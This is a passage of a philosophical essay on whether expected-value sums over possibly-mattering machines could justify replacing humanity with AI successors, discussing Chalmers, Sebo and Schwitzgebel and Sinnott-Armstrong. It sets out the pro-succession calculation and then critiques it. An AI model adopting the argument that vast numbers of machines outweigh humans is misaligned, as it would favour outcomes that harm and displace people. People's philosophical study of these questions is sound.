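A large enough number of machines might seem to justify the exchange even if each is worth very little. In discussing his trolley cases, Chalmers is inclined to think that zombies don't matter, but he could be wrong. If there is one chance in a thousand that a zombie matters as much as a conscious chicken, he thinks it is reasonable to let one chicken die to save a thousand zombies.

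The calculation multiplies the number of beings by the chance that they matter and by how much each would matter if it did. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter, and each would then matter as much as a chicken, a thousand zombies count for as much as one chicken. The calculation favours saving the zombies over the chicken if there are more than a thousand of them. A billion zombies would count for as much as a million chickens.

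The same method applies to humans. Suppose, for illustration, that one person counts for as much as a thousand chickens, so eight billion people count for as much as eight trillion. Eight quadrillion machines would balance them if the chance that the machines matter is one in a thousand, and eight quintillion would if it is one in a million. Adding the value of animals and forests raises the number again, but software is easy to copy, and successors that spread to other planets might eventually reach any number we name.

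Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong show how similar calculations could favour insects. There are about ten quintillion insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, together they count for as much as ten trillion humans, more than a thousand times the number alive. One result of this kind is that, other things being equal, we should prefer ants to humans if the ants would have more pleasure in total. The philosopher Jeff Sebo calls this the "rebugnant conclusion", after Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" about vast populations with lives barely worth living. Sebo accepts the rebugnant conclusion in principle, though he thinks there are practical reasons to keep humans around for now.

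Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong wonder whether Sebo's principles could also lead to a planet covered in server farms, with humans as maintenance staff, for the sake of a one per cent chance that the servers hold a hundred trillion blissful minds. The expected number of blissful minds would be a trillion, over a hundred times the present human population.

In the server-farm example, the doubt is about whether the machines feel anything. Chalmers's sum involves a moral doubt, since he would hesitate to kill a planet of zombies even if he were certain they were not conscious. Only the moral doubt applies to the machine world, where nothing feels anything.

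### Should the numbers decide?

Chalmers's example is about saving zombies that already exist, while succession would mean creating new machines. Someone can think it right to save a thousand zombies over a chicken, yet see no reason to kill a chicken to build a thousand zombies. Moving from saving to creating requires the assumption that adding beings makes the world better. Frick would not accept this, and anyone who does must also assume that the machines' existence would be good on balance. If minds without feelings can be well off, presumably they can be badly off too, perhaps because they want things they never get. If enough of the machines had such unmet wants, that would count against building them.

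Counting individuals is also a poor way to measure some kinds of value. An ecocentrist would not calculate a forest's value by multiplying the value of one tree. If diversity is part of the forest's value, another million trees of the same species may add almost nothing. Finneron-Burns remarks that the Great Sphinx may be so valuable partly because there is only one. Similarly, a trillion copies of one theorem-proving program might be worth little more than one copy. It is also unclear how many machines there are when one system runs on a thousand processors, and it would be strange if an engineer could multiply the value of the world by dividing a program into more parts.

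This objection is weaker if the machines matter as individuals. Most people think it better to save five strangers than one, however alike the strangers are. If Mogensen's Artemis deserves respect for her own sake, it is hard to see why a second Artemis would deserve less because she came later. Arguments from the number of machines are therefore more convincing when the machines' value is supposed to resemble a person's than when it is supposed to resemble a forest's.

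Many people also think that tiny probabilities should not settle what we do, however much is at stake. Sebo uses the term "Pascal's bugging" for the case in which a very small chance that microbes are sentient, multiplied by their vast numbers, outweighs every human interest. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say that we need not act as if a harm were certain when its probability is one in a trillion. But one in a thousand is not tiny, and people guard against much smaller risks each time they fasten a seat belt. An objector has to say which probabilities count as tiny, and any exact threshold will look arbitrary.

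Nobody knows how to measure Chalmers's figure. Engineers can estimate how often a bridge will fail by studying other bridges, but there is no record of how often unfeeling minds have turned out to matter morally. Someone who says one in a thousand could as easily have said one in a million, and the machines would then count for a thousandth as much. The difference hardly affects a choice between one chicken and a planet of zombies, because either figure favours the zombies, but it could matter a great deal in a decision to replace humanity.

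Doubt about the value of machines is also a reason to keep the beings whose value is least in dispute. Almost every theory gives weight to people, and most give weight to animals that can suffer. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that advice to err on the side of caution is empty until we say which error we most want to avoid. If the error is destroying something that matters, replacing people with machines that may not matter is not cautious. Replacement would also be hard to reverse. People who postpone it for a century can still change their minds, but if they go ahead and are wrong, there may be nobody left to notice the mistake.

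A strict maximiser of expected value will answer that a large enough number of machines would still justify replacing humanity, and that waiting is bad if it delays something enormously valuable. This answer is consistent, but it relies on a figure that nobody can measure and on the assumption that more machines are better. Some people will instead reject any principle that requires exchanging humanity for a very large number of programs.

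Ignoring machines that already exist would still be risky. In their introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview with Mogensen, Qureshi and Wiblin warn that being wrong about what makes an AI matter could be among the largest moral errors in history, because there may be so many AI systems. If the last human were on a dead planet with a machine that wanted to keep running, she would have nobody to protect from it, so even a small chance that it matters would be a reason to leave it on.
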